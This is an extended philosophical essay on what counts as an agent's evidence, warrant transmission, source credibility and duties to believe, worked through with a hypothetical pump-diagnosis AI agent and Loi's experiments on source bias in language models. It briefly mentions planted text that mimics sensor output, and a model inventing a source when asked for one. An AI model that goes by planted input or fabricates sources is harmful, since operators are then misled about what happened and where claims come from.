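Feldman has defended the view that we have only the evidence we are currently thinking of. Perrine (2018), in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession*, objects that we would then lose most of our knowledge whenever our attention was elsewhere. Perrine knows, for example, that he lives in China even when he is in a dreamless sleep. For the pump agent, the nearest thing to thinking of something is probably having it in the context window. Log entries and tool results would then count as evidence, but stored notes would not until the agent opened them. Even this may count too much as evidence, since a model can process a long file and give an answer that most of the file did not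 affect.

At the other extreme, everything we have stored might count as our evidence. Perrine reports a counterexample from the philosopher Kevin McCain. Sara has a memory that it rained on the third of March when she was three, but she would need years of training and therapy to recall it. She doesn't seem justified in believing that it rained that day. Similarly, a model's weights may hold facts that the model would produce only after further fine-tuning, or in reply to one peculiar wording of a question. It would be odd to criticise the pump agent for ignoring such facts.

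McCain's account lies in between. He holds that information is available to us as evidence on a question if we are aware of it or disposed to bring it to mind when we reflect on that question. So if the agent opens its notes whenever someone asks about the pump, the notes are arguably part of its evidence about P before it opens them. Perrine objects with the case of Ray, a prejudiced scholar whose own careful studies support one of his conclusions. Ray can summarise the studies if someone asks, but when he considers why the conclusion is true, only his prejudices come to mind. On McCain's account the studies aren't part of Ray's evidence, but Perrine thinks they clearly are. A model may be in Ray's position if it can describe a study of seal failures on request but never mentions it when someone asks why a pump failed.

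We could say instead that having evidence requires only being *able* to bring the information to mind by reflecting. Perrine gives the counterexample of Hal, who cannot follow a train of thought but knows that his sister lives in Nashville and remembers visiting her there. On this account, Hal has no evidence of where she lives when he is thinking about something else. The same problem arises for a model whose developers make it answer immediately, with no room to write out any reasoning.

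Stapleford (2012), in *Epistemic Duties and Failure to Understand One's Evidence*, counts whatever a person could recall without new sensory input. He can recall when the University of Marburg was founded, but he would have to look up Martin Luther's date of birth. By this test, facts that the agent reliably recalls from its weights are part of its evidence, and its stored notes are not, because opening a file puts new text into its input. This is hard to accept for notes that the agent always consults, since it has no other way of remembering earlier sessions. It seems better to treat such notes as memory and to treat the unopened folder with the photograph as something the agent has yet to investigate. (An agent that carelessly left the folder closed might still be at fault. Beddor cites Hilary Kornblith's view that justification depends partly on how someone gathered their evidence.)

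Stapleford also counts as evidence the basic rules of logic and whatever they let us derive from the rest of our evidence. If someone believes two things, we can tell that denying one of them would conflict with her evidence without knowing what else she believes. But if she believes that Angela Merkel lives in Hamburg, we can't tell whether "the chancellor lives in Berlin" conflicts with her evidence until we know who she thinks the chancellor is. If basic arithmetic works like logic, which Stapleford leaves open, the agent's evidence already includes Q once it reads that there are 412 entries.

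On Timothy Williamson's account, our evidence is what we know, so it depends on the facts as well as on what we can access. If the leak sensor worked properly, the pump agent may know that the seal leaked at 02:10, and this is part of its evidence. If the sensor misfired, the agent knows only that the log has an entry reporting a leak. Two agents with identical context windows could therefore have different evidence. Feldman and Conee reject this because they think justification depends only on mental states that a person could be in whether or not things are as they seem. They also think all evidence ultimately consists of experiences. If they are right and the agent has no experiences, it has no evidence. Applying their view to such a system requires a substitute for experience, and the most obvious one is the text in its input.

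It then matters whether the evidence is the text or what the text reports. Beddor discusses Erwin, who sees what looks like a red vase. Someone then tells him that it is a white vase under a red light. Erwin is no longer justified in believing that the vase is red, so his evidence should not include that claim, but it can still include his experience of seeing something that looks red. Likewise, "the log shows a leak at 02:10" remains part of the agent's evidence even if the sensor turns out to be faulty, whereas "the seal leaked at 02:10" does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prominent version of Bayesianism identifies our evidence with what we are certain of. This gives much the same result, because the agent can be practically certain of what the log shows without being certain of what happened to the pump.

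### Conclusions whose sources are gone

Beddor describes a case from Alvin Goldman in which Ichabod forms a belief on excellent evidence, then gradually forgets the evidence but keeps the belief. Goldman thinks the belief could still be justified. Something like this happens to language models on a large scale, because training changes the weights and normally keeps no record of which documents changed them. Suppose the pump agent's training text included hundreds of maintenance reports, and the agent concluded from them that bearings usually fail before seals. It cannot consult the reports, and if someone asks for a source, it may make one up.

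For many evidentialists, the reports no longer help justify the agent's belief. *Evidentialism, Time-Slice Mentalism, and Dreamless Asleep* attributes to Conee, Feldman and McCain the view that only a person's present mental states determine what they are justified in believing. Evidentialists could still appeal to evidence the agent has now. If its instructions include the results of a test in which it answered most questions about pumps correctly, those results support the generalisation. Otherwise, the agent has at best something like an apparent memory that bearings usually fail first.

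Reliabilists such as Goldman hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. They would therefore look at the agent's history, whereas an evidentialist would look mainly at what the agent has available now. A reliabilist would ask how accurate the reports were and how well training extracts generalisations from such text. If the reports were accurate and training does this well, the agent's generalisation can be justified even though the agent can't cite a single report. If the technicians who wrote the reports blamed bearings out of habit, the generalisation isn't justified, although the agent may have no way of knowing this.

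Ichabod had evidence and drew a conclusion from it, so his memory might preserve the justification that the evidence gave him. The agent may never have had the reports as evidence and believed the generalisation because of them, since each report only shifted its weights slightly in pre-training. If so, the weights have no such justification to preserve, and reliabilism offers a better defence of the generalisation than an appeal to memory does.

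It is less of a problem that a model reconstructs what it learned instead of looking it up. Philosophers traditionally compared memory to a storehouse or a recording device, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* explains, and a model's weights would make a poor storehouse. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, the prevailing view is now that human remembering normally generates new content too, and that this does not generally make it less accurate. We would have to test whether it makes a particular model less accurate.

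### How far the records support P

Philosophers also disagree about when evidence supports a belief. Beddor mentions three theories. On probabilistic theories, the degree of support is the probability of the proposition given the evidence. On explanationist theories, evidence supports a proposition if the best explanation of the evidence entails it. On "normic" theories, the proposition has to be true in all the most normal situations in which the evidence is true.

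The theories agree about Q but may disagree about P. A leaking seal that let water into the bearing would explain both alarms, so an explanationist might say that the records already support believing P. But there is nothing abnormal about a noisy bearing that begins to fail while its temperature sensor is offline, so on a normic theory the records don't support believing P, however probable they make it.

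Probability theory lets us calculate how much the records should raise the agent's credence in P. The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose that before the agent reads about the alarms, its general picture of pumps and the technician's note about the noisy bearing together make a credence of 0.20 in P reasonable. This is the prior. The odds of P are the probability that P is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the prior odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The log's report of the alarms has a likelihood ratio of 8, meaning that the log would be eight times as likely to contain it if the seal failed first as if the seal did not. Bayes's theorem tells us to multiply:

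odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The new odds are 0.25 × 8 = 2. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability of 2/3, or about 0.67.

The prior makes a large difference. If the agent had started with a prior of 0.50, the same report would have raised its credence to 0.89. The reliability of the forgotten maintenance reports therefore matters. If the technicians' habit of blaming bearings produced the agent's low prior, the agent is underestimating P, even if it interprets the log perfectly.

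Suppose the agent then finds a shift summary that also describes a leak alarm at 02:10 and an overheating alarm at 02:40, both copied from the log. If the agent treats the summary as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, it multiplies its odds again, to 16, and raises its credence to 0.94. This is a mistake, because the summary would repeat the log's lines whether or not the seal failed first. Given the log, the summary's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the credence should stay at 0.67.

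Some documents are partly copies. If the summary's author would always repeat the log's order of failure when it was right, but would catch one mistake in ten, the summary's likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The agent's credence should then rise from 0.67 to 0.69.

A separate test can raise the agent's credence. Suppose a laboratory examines the wear on the seal without seeing the log, and gets a result that is ten times as likely if the seal failed first as if it did not. The test is separate only if the log's report doesn't change the probability of that result, either when we assume P is true or when we assume P is false. The agent can then multiply its odds of 2 by 10, which gives odds of 20 and a credence of about 0.95.

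An agent that counts the copy twice ends up at almost the same credence as an agent that has the laboratory result. An assessor can't tell from the final credence whether the agent made a mistake, or which one, though researchers can measure how a model's credence changes when they add or remove a document. AI agents have many opportunities to count the same evidence more than once. Ten web pages may all repeat one press release. If an agent answers the same question ten times, or asks another copy of the same model, the answers are likely to share any error that comes from the weights.

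### What the records cannot show about themselves

The likelihood ratio of 8 assumes that the log is reasonably trustworthy. The agent can't get its first reason to trust the log by reading in it that the seal leaked at 02:10 and inferring that the entry is correct. Nor could it get a reason to trust the log's clock that way.

In *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference*, Wright (2003) distinguishes transmission from closure. In transmission, we *get* warrant for a conclusion by inferring it. Closure says only that if we have warrant for the premises of a valid argument, we also have warrant for its conclusion. Closure can hold while transmission fails if we needed warrant for the conclusion before we could have any for the premises. Philosophers used to assume that the two were equivalent, as Wright (2012) recalls in *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement*.

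In one of Wright's examples, we hear an airport gate attendant utter the words of a final boarding call, and infer that she has told passengers in English that boarding is about to close. It follows that she understands some English. But we can't learn that she understands English in this way, because the sounds are evidence of an announcement only if we can already take for granted that she does. In general, transmission fails when evidence supports a premise only given background information that the premise itself entails. In the pump case, the agent must already be able to take the log to be reasonably trustworthy for the entry to support the claim that the seal leaked.

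The problem is with this particular evidence for the premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a variation on another of Wright's cases, in which we can't tell the twins Jessica and Jocelyn apart. Seeing a girl who looks like Jessica gives us no reason to conclude that she isn't Jocelyn, but seeing Jessica's name in her passport gives us one. If the agent learns from a camera that water was spraying from the seal at 02:10, it can infer that the log entry was correct. It can also gain some reason to trust the log by comparing many entries with other instruments.

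The encyclopedia describes Roger White's probabilistic argument for a similar conclusion. Let F be the hypothesis that someone forged the entry and there was no leak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before opening the log the agent gives F a probability of 1% and gives a 25% probability to finding an entry that reports the leak. If F is true, the agent is certain to find the entry, so finding it raises the probability of F to 0.01/0.25, or 4%. The agent's credence that F is false falls from 99% to 96%, so reading the entry cannot have been its reason for believing that F is false. And because a leak at 02:10 would rule out F, the agent's credence in the leak can't be higher than 96%.

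This supports Wright's verdict, but it does not capture everything he says about what a warrant depends on. *Wright Okasha and Chandler on Transmission Failure* argues that two earlier probabilistic models of his explanation fail, and proposes a third.

The same difficulty can arise before the agent considers what an entry means. Suppose a file contains planted text that looks exactly like sensor output. The pump agent may treat the planted text and real output the same way, because nothing in its input distinguishes them. If it takes the text to be real output, it can validly infer that the text isn't planted, but this inference gives it no reason to believe that. Wright developed a separate analysis of such cases for human perception. If the animals we see at the zoo are zebras, they aren't cleverly disguised mules. But a casual look doesn't test for disguises, so we must already be entitled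 to discount them.

According to the encyclopedia, Brian McLaughlin objected that this analysis would rule out too much. Jessica Brown illustrates his objection with an animal in the garbage. If we can see that it is a fox, surely we can conclude that it isn't a cat, even though our eyes could be wrong. Wright later replied that transmission fails only if the possibility we want to exclude would undermine something our method presupposes. A cat in the garbage would not make looking a bad way to identify animals, but a disguised mule would. Planted text would likewise make reading the input a bad way to find out what the sensor detected, so the pump agent's inference still fails.

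James Pryor rejects Wright's account of perception. He thinks that an experience of a hand gives us immediate justification for believing there is a hand, without our first needing a reason to trust our senses, unless we have some reason for doubt. On this view, the argument from "here is a hand" to "there is a material world" transmits justification, though it won't persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion. Even if Pryor is right, this doesn't obviously help the pump agent, because a log entry is more like an announcement or an instrument reading than an experience of a hand. Its bearing on the pump depends on what the entry means and how the sensor works.

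None of this shows that the agent is wrong to rely on the log. According to Wright, we are entitled to accept some very basic presuppositions of inquiry without evidence. Annalisa Coliva thinks that they can't be justified and that we only need to assume them. But "this factory's log is accurate" is hardly a basic presupposition of all inquiry, and the agent could find evidence for or against it. That evidence can't initially come from accepting the log's entries as true.

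The agent has the same problem with its own reliability. Suppose it reads each of the 412 log entries, concludes that the event took place, notes that it concluded this, and counts itself right. It will score 412 out of 412 without having checked anything. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and it is awkward for reliabilists. If the agent does read logs and observe its own outputs reliably, then each step comes from a reliable process, and a simple form of reliabilism seems to imply that the agent has learned that it is reliable.

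Marc Alspector-Kelly's explanation of transmission failure, as the encyclopedia presents it, helps show what is wrong here. He considers someone who asks an informant whether she is sincere. She will say yes either way, so her answer can't give anyone the kind of warrant that knowledge requires. The agent's scoring procedure has the same problem, because it would also give full marks to a careless reader. Asking the agent whether it is accurate would fail in the same way if its developers had trained it to sound confident. Comparing its conclusions with what engineers found when they took pumps apart is a real test, because an unreliable agent would probably do badly.

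### Who wrote it

An agent that has some reason to trust its documents must still decide how much weight to give each author. Suppose the factory's maintenance chief writes that the seal failed first, although the factory would then lose its warranty claim. The bearing's manufacturer writes the same sentence, which would clear the manufacturer of blame. Say, again with invented numbers, that the chief would write this 60% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, while the manufacturer would write it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% if it were false. The likelihood ratios are 6 for the chief and 1.5 for the manufacturer. If the agent's credence in P starts at 0.20, the chief's message alone raises it to 0.60, and the manufacturer's message alone raises it only to 0.27.

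In *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), the philosopher Michele Loi argues that AI systems need explicit norms for how they weigh evidence, treat sources and express uncertainty. He calls these norms an epistemic constitution, and would model them on the written principles that the company Anthropic uses to train its models to behave ethically. Loi doesn't assume that the systems have beliefs, since the norms would apply to the way they evaluate claims and express confidence.

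Loi's evidence comes partly from an experiment in which models rated the strength of arguments that he attributed to different organisations. If a model simply preferred one organisation, its ratings of all that organisation's arguments would rise by the same amount, and an argument that was simply better would get a higher rating under either name. Loi crossed pairs of arguments with pairs of organisations to look for differences that neither explanation could produce. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the effect of the name depended on the argument's content. The model gave a national-security argument a mean rating of 0.359 when Loi attributed it to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when he attributed it to the College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the ratings were 0.742 and 0.721.

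One explanation is that the model lowers an argument's rating when it judges that organisation unlikely to make it. In an earlier, smaller set of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave such a reason, but it once rated a politician's argument higher because the position was surprising for him. Loi acknowledges that these written reasons may not reflect how the model reached its ratings. GPT-4o showed little of the effect on the pairs he tested.

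The experiment doesn't show that the models should ignore names. Loi distinguishes verification, where we can check a claim ourselves, from testimony, where we have to rely on someone's word. The author is irrelevant to Q, because the agent can count the entries. But when the maintenance chief says something that will cost the factory money, it matters that he said it. Loi objects that the models' explanations didn't separate the questions of whether the argument is good, whether the source is credible, and whether the source really said it. If the agent doubts that the chief wrote the message, it should give the message less weight as testimony, but it shouldn't conclude that the message's reasoning is flawed.

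Loi considers two kinds of constitution. A "Platonic" one sets fixed standards of correct reasoning and treats sources as irrelevant by default. A "Liberal" one sets procedures, such as making one's reasons open to challenge, and lets the system judge in context how much to trust a source. Its policies would be only those that nobody committed to cooperative, self-correcting inquiry could reasonably reject. Loi prefers the Liberal kind. He accepts that a Platonic constitution could include rules about sources, such as "give more credit to people who speak against their own interests", but he doubts that anyone could write such rules for every situation. The pump case partly supports his doubt. If the chief doesn't know the terms of the warranty, then as far as he knows he isn't speaking against his own interests, and the rule would give his message too much credit. But this doesn't show that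 a model would do better by using its own judgment than by following a crude rule, and Loi's experiments don't test this.

Norms that nobody could reasonably reject also don't always help a system find the truth. One of Loi's principles requires a system to represent disagreements fairly. The factory and the bearing company might both insist on this, but representing their positions fairly doesn't change how likely it is that the seal failed first. The principle of giving credit to costly testimony does help, because it applies only where the cost makes the testimony more likely to be true.

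Another principle, provenance, requires a system to distinguish claims it learned in training from those it inferred, retrieved or read in its context. The pump agent can trace the alarms to lines in the log, which the operator can check. It can trace its view that bearings usually fail first no further than its training. Even saying that would be useful, because the operator could then replace the agent's prior of 0.20 with one based on the factory's breakdown records.

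## Does strong evidence require belief, favour it or only permit it?

The pump agent has strong evidence that the seal failed first (P), now that it has the backup sensor's readings and the technician's note has turned out to be about another pump. It has conclusive evidence that the log has an even number of entries (Q). If strong evidence always required belief, the agent would be at fault until it believed both. That is plausible for P, at least once the operator has asked about it, but it is hard to accept for Q, and there are endlessly many propositions like Q.

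### Nelson's argument against duties to believe

Nelson concludes from the endless supply of such propositions that evidence never requires us to believe anything. He speaks of the infinite "fecundity" of evidence. If the log has 412 entries, then it has more than 411 and more than 410, the number of entries is not prime, and either there are 412 entries or someone wrote the log on the moon. We can set out his argument in six steps:

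1. A positive epistemic duty to believe something would have to rest wholly on the believer's evidence, and not also on the believer's aims, desires or moral duties.
2. Any body of evidence supports endlessly many propositions.
3. Nothing in the evidence marks out some of these as the ones to believe.
4. So if the evidence required us to believe any of them, it would require us to believe them all.
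5. Nobody can believe them all, and nobody is at fault for failing to.
6. So evidence never requires us to believe anything, and we have no positive epistemic duties.

An agent can't use strength of evidence to choose the right propositions to believe, so it is no objection to step 3 that evidence supports some propositions more strongly than others. The agent's evidence for Q is better than its evidence for P, and its evidence that either there are 412 entries or the moon is made of cheese is at least as good as its evidence that there are 412 entries. An agent that believed the best-supported propositions first would never get as far as forming a belief about the pump.

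The argument does not rule out duties not to believe things, because we can obey endlessly many of them at once. As Ichikawa notes, the philosopher Clayton Littlejohn has pointed out that withholding judgment is enough to conform to them. That is harder than it sounds. A person can avoid lying by keeping quiet, but beliefs arise without anyone willing them, as Stapleford observes in a reply to Nelson, so a person who does nothing about the evidence will still end up with false ones. Still, Nelson only needs it to be possible to obey all the negative duties together.

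### Replies to Nelson

In that reply, *Imperfect epistemic duties and the justificational fecundity of evidence* (2013), Stapleford accepts that we probably never have a duty to add any particular belief, but denies that this rules out positive duties altogether. Kant distinguished duties to perform particular acts from imperfect duties, which require us to adopt a policy but leave open when and how far to act on it. The duty to help others is imperfect, since no rule specifies whom we must help today. Stapleford thinks we have a similar duty to reflect on our evidence, with no procedure for deciding when to reflect, how much, or on what. In support, he argues that when we say we should have thought harder about something, we are usually apologising for failing to deliberate.

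An agent that never reflected on anything it read would violate this duty. Skipping Q would not violate it, and skipping P might not either, if the agent had reflected enough on other matters. Stapleford's duty is compatible with endless evidence because it doesn't specify which questions to settle, so it can't explain why the agent should settle the question about the pump.

Ichikawa thinks we have duties to hold particular beliefs. He gives a deliberately boring example so that nobody can attribute the mistake in it to immorality. A leashed dog walks past Egerton in a park and wags its tail at him. Later his partner asks whether he saw any dogs, and he sincerely says he doesn't know. He remembers the animal well, but wonders whether it was a disguised pig or a robot. Egerton has no false belief about the dog, and his caution harms nobody, but he has clearly made a mistake, because he should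 believe that he saw a dog.

Ichikawa looks for a norm that explains this within the "knowledge-first" programme, which uses knowledge to explain other epistemic notions. "Believe what you know" fails because knowing something already involves believing it, so nobody could violate the norm. Another candidate is that you ought to believe something if you would know it were you to believe it. Ichikawa's counterexample is Rohan, who is searching his house for a necklace that his niece borrowed. He has excellent evidence that she lost it elsewhere, but he charitably keeps an open mind. He ought to believe that it isn't in the third drawer. But he is superstitious about that drawer, and if he came to believe this, superstition would be the cause. He wouldn't know it, so the proposed norm doesn't require him to believe it. The pump agent could be in the same position. If it is undecided about P,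 and a hint from the operator is what would most likely make it decide, then it would not know P if it came to believe it. It surely doesn't follow that the log puts it under no pressure to believe P.

Being "in a position to know" fits Rohan better, because he has a way to gain the knowledge even if he wouldn't use it. Ichikawa warns that this notion may depend on ordinary ideas about evidence and justification, in which case the explanation would no longer rest on knowledge. The notion also faces Nelson's problem. A moment ago Rohan opened the second drawer, saw at a glance that the necklace wasn't there, and closed it. His father's journal was in there too, but he took no interest in it. For a few seconds he is in a position to know that the journal is in the drawer, yet he does nothing wrong by not believing it.

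So Ichikawa adds a condition. On one version of his norm, you ought to believe the answer to a question if you consider the question and are in a position to know the answer. On another, the duty also applies if you *should* consider the question. Egerton meets the condition because he has considered whether he saw a dog, but Rohan hasn't considered whether the journal is in the drawer and has no reason to. Likewise, the agent that has been asked about the pump and can now know that the seal failed first ought to believe that it did. It has no duty to believe Q unless someone raises the question of Q.

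The two versions differ when an agent ignores an important question. If the agent never asks whether the leak sensor was working, it has no duty under the first version to believe anything about the sensor. Under the second it may have such a duty, but then we need to know which questions an agent should consider. Ichikawa doubts that we can answer this without appealing to practical or moral matters.

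Nelson could object that a duty that depends on what someone is considering doesn't rest wholly on evidence. Ichikawa replies that a duty can be epistemic even if what triggers it isn't. Where he lives, people have to clear the snow in front of their houses by 10 a.m. That duty is legal, although the snowfall that triggers it is not a legal fact. He adds that many philosophers think practical stakes can affect whether a belief is epistemically permissible, and that nobody dismisses their view as incoherent. I think he is right, but his reply doesn't affect much of Nelson's conclusion, because both hold that evidence alone doesn't require belief. They disagree about whether a duty that comes from evidence together with a question should be called epistemic.

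Other philosophers disagree about whether a question is needed. In *Epistemic Oughts of Attention*, Simion defends the principle that we ought to form a belief if we have sufficient and undefeated evidence for it. She contrasts this with Stewart Cohen's view that we ought to do so only if we also attend to the proposition. Taken at face value, Simion's principle requires the agent to believe Q. Ichikawa thinks cases like the journal count against her principle, and Cohen's condition avoids this objection.

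McGrath replies differently, by considering what we should do when we learn that we are wrong. Suppose the agent has concluded from the technician's note that the bearing failed first. It then reads that the note concerned another pump and that the bearing was still cool at 02:35, long after the leak. Everyone agrees that it should now give up its belief, which is a negative duty. The sensible way to do so is to reason from the new readings to the conclusion that the bearing did not fail first, and to drop the old belief for that reason. McGrath argues that in some cases like this, we should give up a belief by reasoning that involves coming to believe its negation. If so, as he put it in a lecture on the same topic, accepting certain standard negative duties commits us to positive ones.

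This reply avoids step 3 of Nelson's argument without appealing to anyone's interests. The agent's evidence is relevant to endlessly many propositions, but the agent already believes one of them, and that singles out its negation. The weak point is the claim that the agent has to come to believe the negation. It could instead stop believing that the bearing failed first and have no view about which part did. McGrath therefore needs cases where suspending judgment would not be an adequate response to the counterevidence, and the new sensor readings seem to provide one. But even if this works, it establishes duties only for believers who start with a mistaken belief, not for an agent that has no view about the pump yet.

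McGrath also distinguishes simple, compound and disjunctive duties. A duty to believe P is simple, a duty to drop one belief and form another is compound, and a duty either to believe P or to stop relying on it in one's plans is disjunctive. Nelson argues against simple duties. An agent could have a compound or disjunctive duty even if no belief were required of it in isolation.

McGrath thinks people can have such duties even when they don't appreciate how strong their evidence is. Someone with strong evidence that a vaccine is safe may be open to criticism for not believing it, even if the evidence doesn't persuade them. But he thinks that what we should believe also depends on our abilities and opportunities. What the agent should believe would then depend partly on whether it can compare two timestamps and has enough computing budget left to do so.

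Some philosophers would grant that the agent ought to believe P but say that the duty is moral. In *Why There are no Epistemic Duties*, Wrenn compares epistemic duties to a supposed category of parental duties that are independent of morality. He thinks both categories are superfluous, since parents who neglect a sick child are already failing morally. He holds that we have some moral obligation, which other considerations can outweigh, to do whatever is likely to promote people's ends best. He infers that anyone who considers a proposition has some moral obligation to take the attitude that their evidence makes appropriate.

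This account fits P naturally, since the factory needs to know what broke, but it works less well for Q. If someone idly considers whether the number of entries is even, it is hard to see whose ends depend on the answer. Yet suspending judgment after learning that there are 412 entries would still be a mistake. Egerton's mistake is similar. Wrenn could answer that careless thinking about trivial matters leads to careless thinking about important ones, but it needn't always.

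Wrenn also discusses Richard Feldman's suggestion that epistemic duties come with the role of being a believer, just as a duty to explain things clearly comes with being a teacher. Such duties don't require voluntary control, because a teacher who can't explain clearly is still a bad teacher. This would make the suggestion easier to apply to an AI system, since it is unclear how much control such a system has over its beliefs. Wrenn objects that we need an account of good performance in the role that doesn't already mention epistemic duties. Nelson's problem would also remain, because we would still have to say whether a good believer believes Q.

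### Reasons without duties

Even if Nelson is right and all these replies fail, it doesn't follow that the agent has no reason to believe Q. Steps 4 and 5 work because an agent can hardly be required to do something impossible. But an agent can have reasons to do more things than it is able to do. In a library with ten thousand good books, a reader has a reason to read each one, even though nobody has time to read them all. Similarly, the agent's evidence could favour each of endlessly many beliefs without requiring any of them, so Nelson's argument doesn't refute Favouring.

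Stapleford comes close to this position. He suggests that there may be a "deflated" sense of "ought" in which we ought to believe every proposition our evidence supports, although we have no duty to believe any particular one. He compares our situation to that of someone who has given generously to the Red Cross, who has violated no duty but may feel that he has fallen short because people elsewhere still need help. Stapleford thinks that denying this deflated "ought" means denying that logic has any authority over what we believe.

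That last claim seems too strong. Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, whom Ichikawa mentions, accepts A and accepts that if A then Z, but remains open-minded about Z. The Tortoise is certainly doing something wrong, but Achilles has asked him about Z. Logical norms could forbid us to reject or suspend judgment on an obvious consequence of our beliefs while leaving us free not to think about it. Logic would then still have plenty of authority, even though nothing would favour believing Q.

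The comparison with charity also makes Favouring look doubtful in the case of Q. A reader who never opens *Middlemarch* has missed something, and people whom a donor couldn't help still need help. An agent that never forms a belief about the parity of its log seems to have missed nothing. One could say that the reason to believe Q is just very weak. But if evidence alone determines how strong the reason is, it should be stronger than the reason to believe P. A defender of Favouring therefore has to say that something besides evidence affects how much a reason to believe weighs. (Some philosophers go further and say that without a suitable aim there is no reason at all.)

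### Cluttering the mind

The most obvious candidate for this extra factor is the time and memory that a new belief takes up. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman rejects the idea that we should believe everything that follows from what we believe, and advises us not to clutter our minds with trivialities. From any belief A we can infer "A or B" for any B we like, then "A or B or C", and so on. Making these inferences takes time, and storing the results takes up memory and makes it harder to remember other things. Harman means his advice as a constraint on the general rules by which we change our beliefs, not as an instruction to inspect each triviality and decide whether to keep it out, since we would have to think about it first. He also suggests that we should add a new belief only if we have some interest in whether it is true.

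Jane Friedman draws a more radical conclusion in *Junk Beliefs and Interest-Driven Epistemology* (2018). If we shouldn't form junk beliefs, however good our evidence for them, then good evidence isn't enough to make a belief permissible. The norms of belief would also have to take our interests into account. This threatens both any duty to believe and Permission, the claim that a believer with adequate evidence for p may believe p. In later work, Friedman gives the example of someone who stands outside the Chrysler Building to count its windows. While counting, she has to ignore the people and traffic around her, although she could learn a great deal by looking at them. Friedman suggests that rational inquirers often have to violate ordinary epistemic norms. McGrath considers this a serious challenge to evidentialism, and it is why he separates being justified in believing something from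 being obliged to believe it.

An evidentialist can say that clutter is only a practical problem, so believing Q wastes the agent's time but is epistemically faultless. Friedman's side can point out that clutter makes us worse at finding out other things, so we lose knowledge and not just convenience. But going without sleep also makes us worse at finding things out, and "go to bed" doesn't seem to be a norm of belief. I think the underlying disagreement between Friedman and the evidentialist is about whether "don't clutter your mind" is more like "go to bed" or more like "don't believe without evidence".

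Harman was thinking of human memory, but his advice still applies to computer storage, because the number of possible trivialities grows much faster than any memory. A line recording that 412 is even takes up a few bytes, and the factory could store billions of such lines. But the 412 entries form 84,666 pairs, and for each pair the agent could record which entry is longer. The entries also form 2 to the power of 412 sets, and for each set there is a fact about whether most of its entries mention the seal. That is about 10 to the power of 124 facts, while the observable universe has only about 10 to the power of 80 atoms.

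Drawing conclusions takes more than storage. The agent has to compute each one, and it can't use the same computation for the leak alarm. If it writes its conclusions into its context window, they take up room there and may distract it from the lines that matter. If it writes them into a file of notes, it will have more to search through later. A person might want to memorise a result that took an afternoon to derive, whereas the agent can work out almost instantly that 412 is even, so it gains nothing by keeping the answer ready. But Harman's advice still applies, because attention and computation are limited in any system that has to get something done.

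We can test how much the advice explains by imagining a case where clutter doesn't matter. Suppose the agent has finished its report, has nothing else to do until morning, and could form the belief that Q without giving anything up. If clutter was the only thing that counted against believing Q, the evidence should now make it better for the agent to form the belief than to sit idle. Some people will accept that, since a true belief has at least some value. Others will think it makes no difference what the agent does. If they are right, clutter explains why there is often a reason *against* believing trivialities, but we need another explanation of why there is no reason *for* believing them.

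### OSCAR

The philosopher John Pollock faced the same problem when he built OSCAR, a computer program designed to reason according to his theory of rational thought, which he described in *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995). A program that drew every conclusion its premises supported would never stop. Pollock therefore made OSCAR's reasoning depend on its interests, meaning the questions it was trying to answer. These questions ultimately came from the part of the system that made plans and required information to do so.

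OSCAR reasoned forwards from what it already accepted, and backwards from a question to other questions whose answers would settle it, until the two lines of reasoning met. Pollock decided for each rule of inference which way the program could use it. Inferring A from "A and B" is safe to do forwards, because it soon comes to an end. Inferring "A or B" from A can go on forever, since B can be any statement, so OSCAR did this only if "A or B" was already one of the questions it was working on.

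Most of OSCAR's inferences were defeasible, which means further information could undermine them. Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion in this case, as when Erwin learned about the red light on the vase. When OSCAR drew a defeasible conclusion, it also searched for defeaters.

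Suppose we give OSCAR the original pump records and ask which part failed first. Working backwards from the question, it looks for when each part began to fail. Working forwards from the leak alarm, it concludes defeasibly that the seal was leaking at 02:10. Because there was no alarm from the bearing until 02:40, it also concludes defeasibly that the bearing was fine at 02:10, and hence that the seal failed first. It then looks for defeaters and finds that the bearing's temperature sensor was offline until 02:30. This undercuts the inference from the absence of an alarm, so OSCAR does not accept P. Once we add the backup sensor's readings and withdraw the technician's note, OSCAR has a new argument that the bearing was still fine when the seal leaked. Nothing defeats this argument, so OSCAR accepts P.

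Q never comes up. OSCAR accepts that there are 412 entries, but no plan or question gives it an interest in whether that number is even. If we asked, it would answer at once. (This depends partly on the programmer. If someone had given OSCAR a forwards rule for classifying every number it came across as odd or even, it would have concluded Q without being asked.)

OSCAR's behaviour fits a norm like the one Ichikawa later proposed, on which evidence calls for a belief once the question comes up, but it doesn't explain why the norm is right. A designer who thought that evidence for Q is a reason to believe Q, but that forming the belief isn't worth the computation, would build the same program as one who thought the evidence is no reason at all.

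OSCAR's interest in which part failed explains why it has any view about P. But that interest is equally an interest in whether P is false, so it can't explain why OSCAR accepts P rather than its negation. Only the sensor readings explain that. Even if an agent's reason to believe P depends on somebody's need for an answer, the evidence still determines which answer that reason favours.

### More than one rational answer

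So far we have assumed that once the agent takes up the question, its evidence allows only one rational answer. In *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), the philosopher Roger White argues that a given body of total evidence always makes only one attitude towards a proposition rational. This view is called uniqueness, and permissivists deny it. Like evidentialism, uniqueness allows the agent to take no attitude towards Q at all, so White could agree with Nelson about Q.

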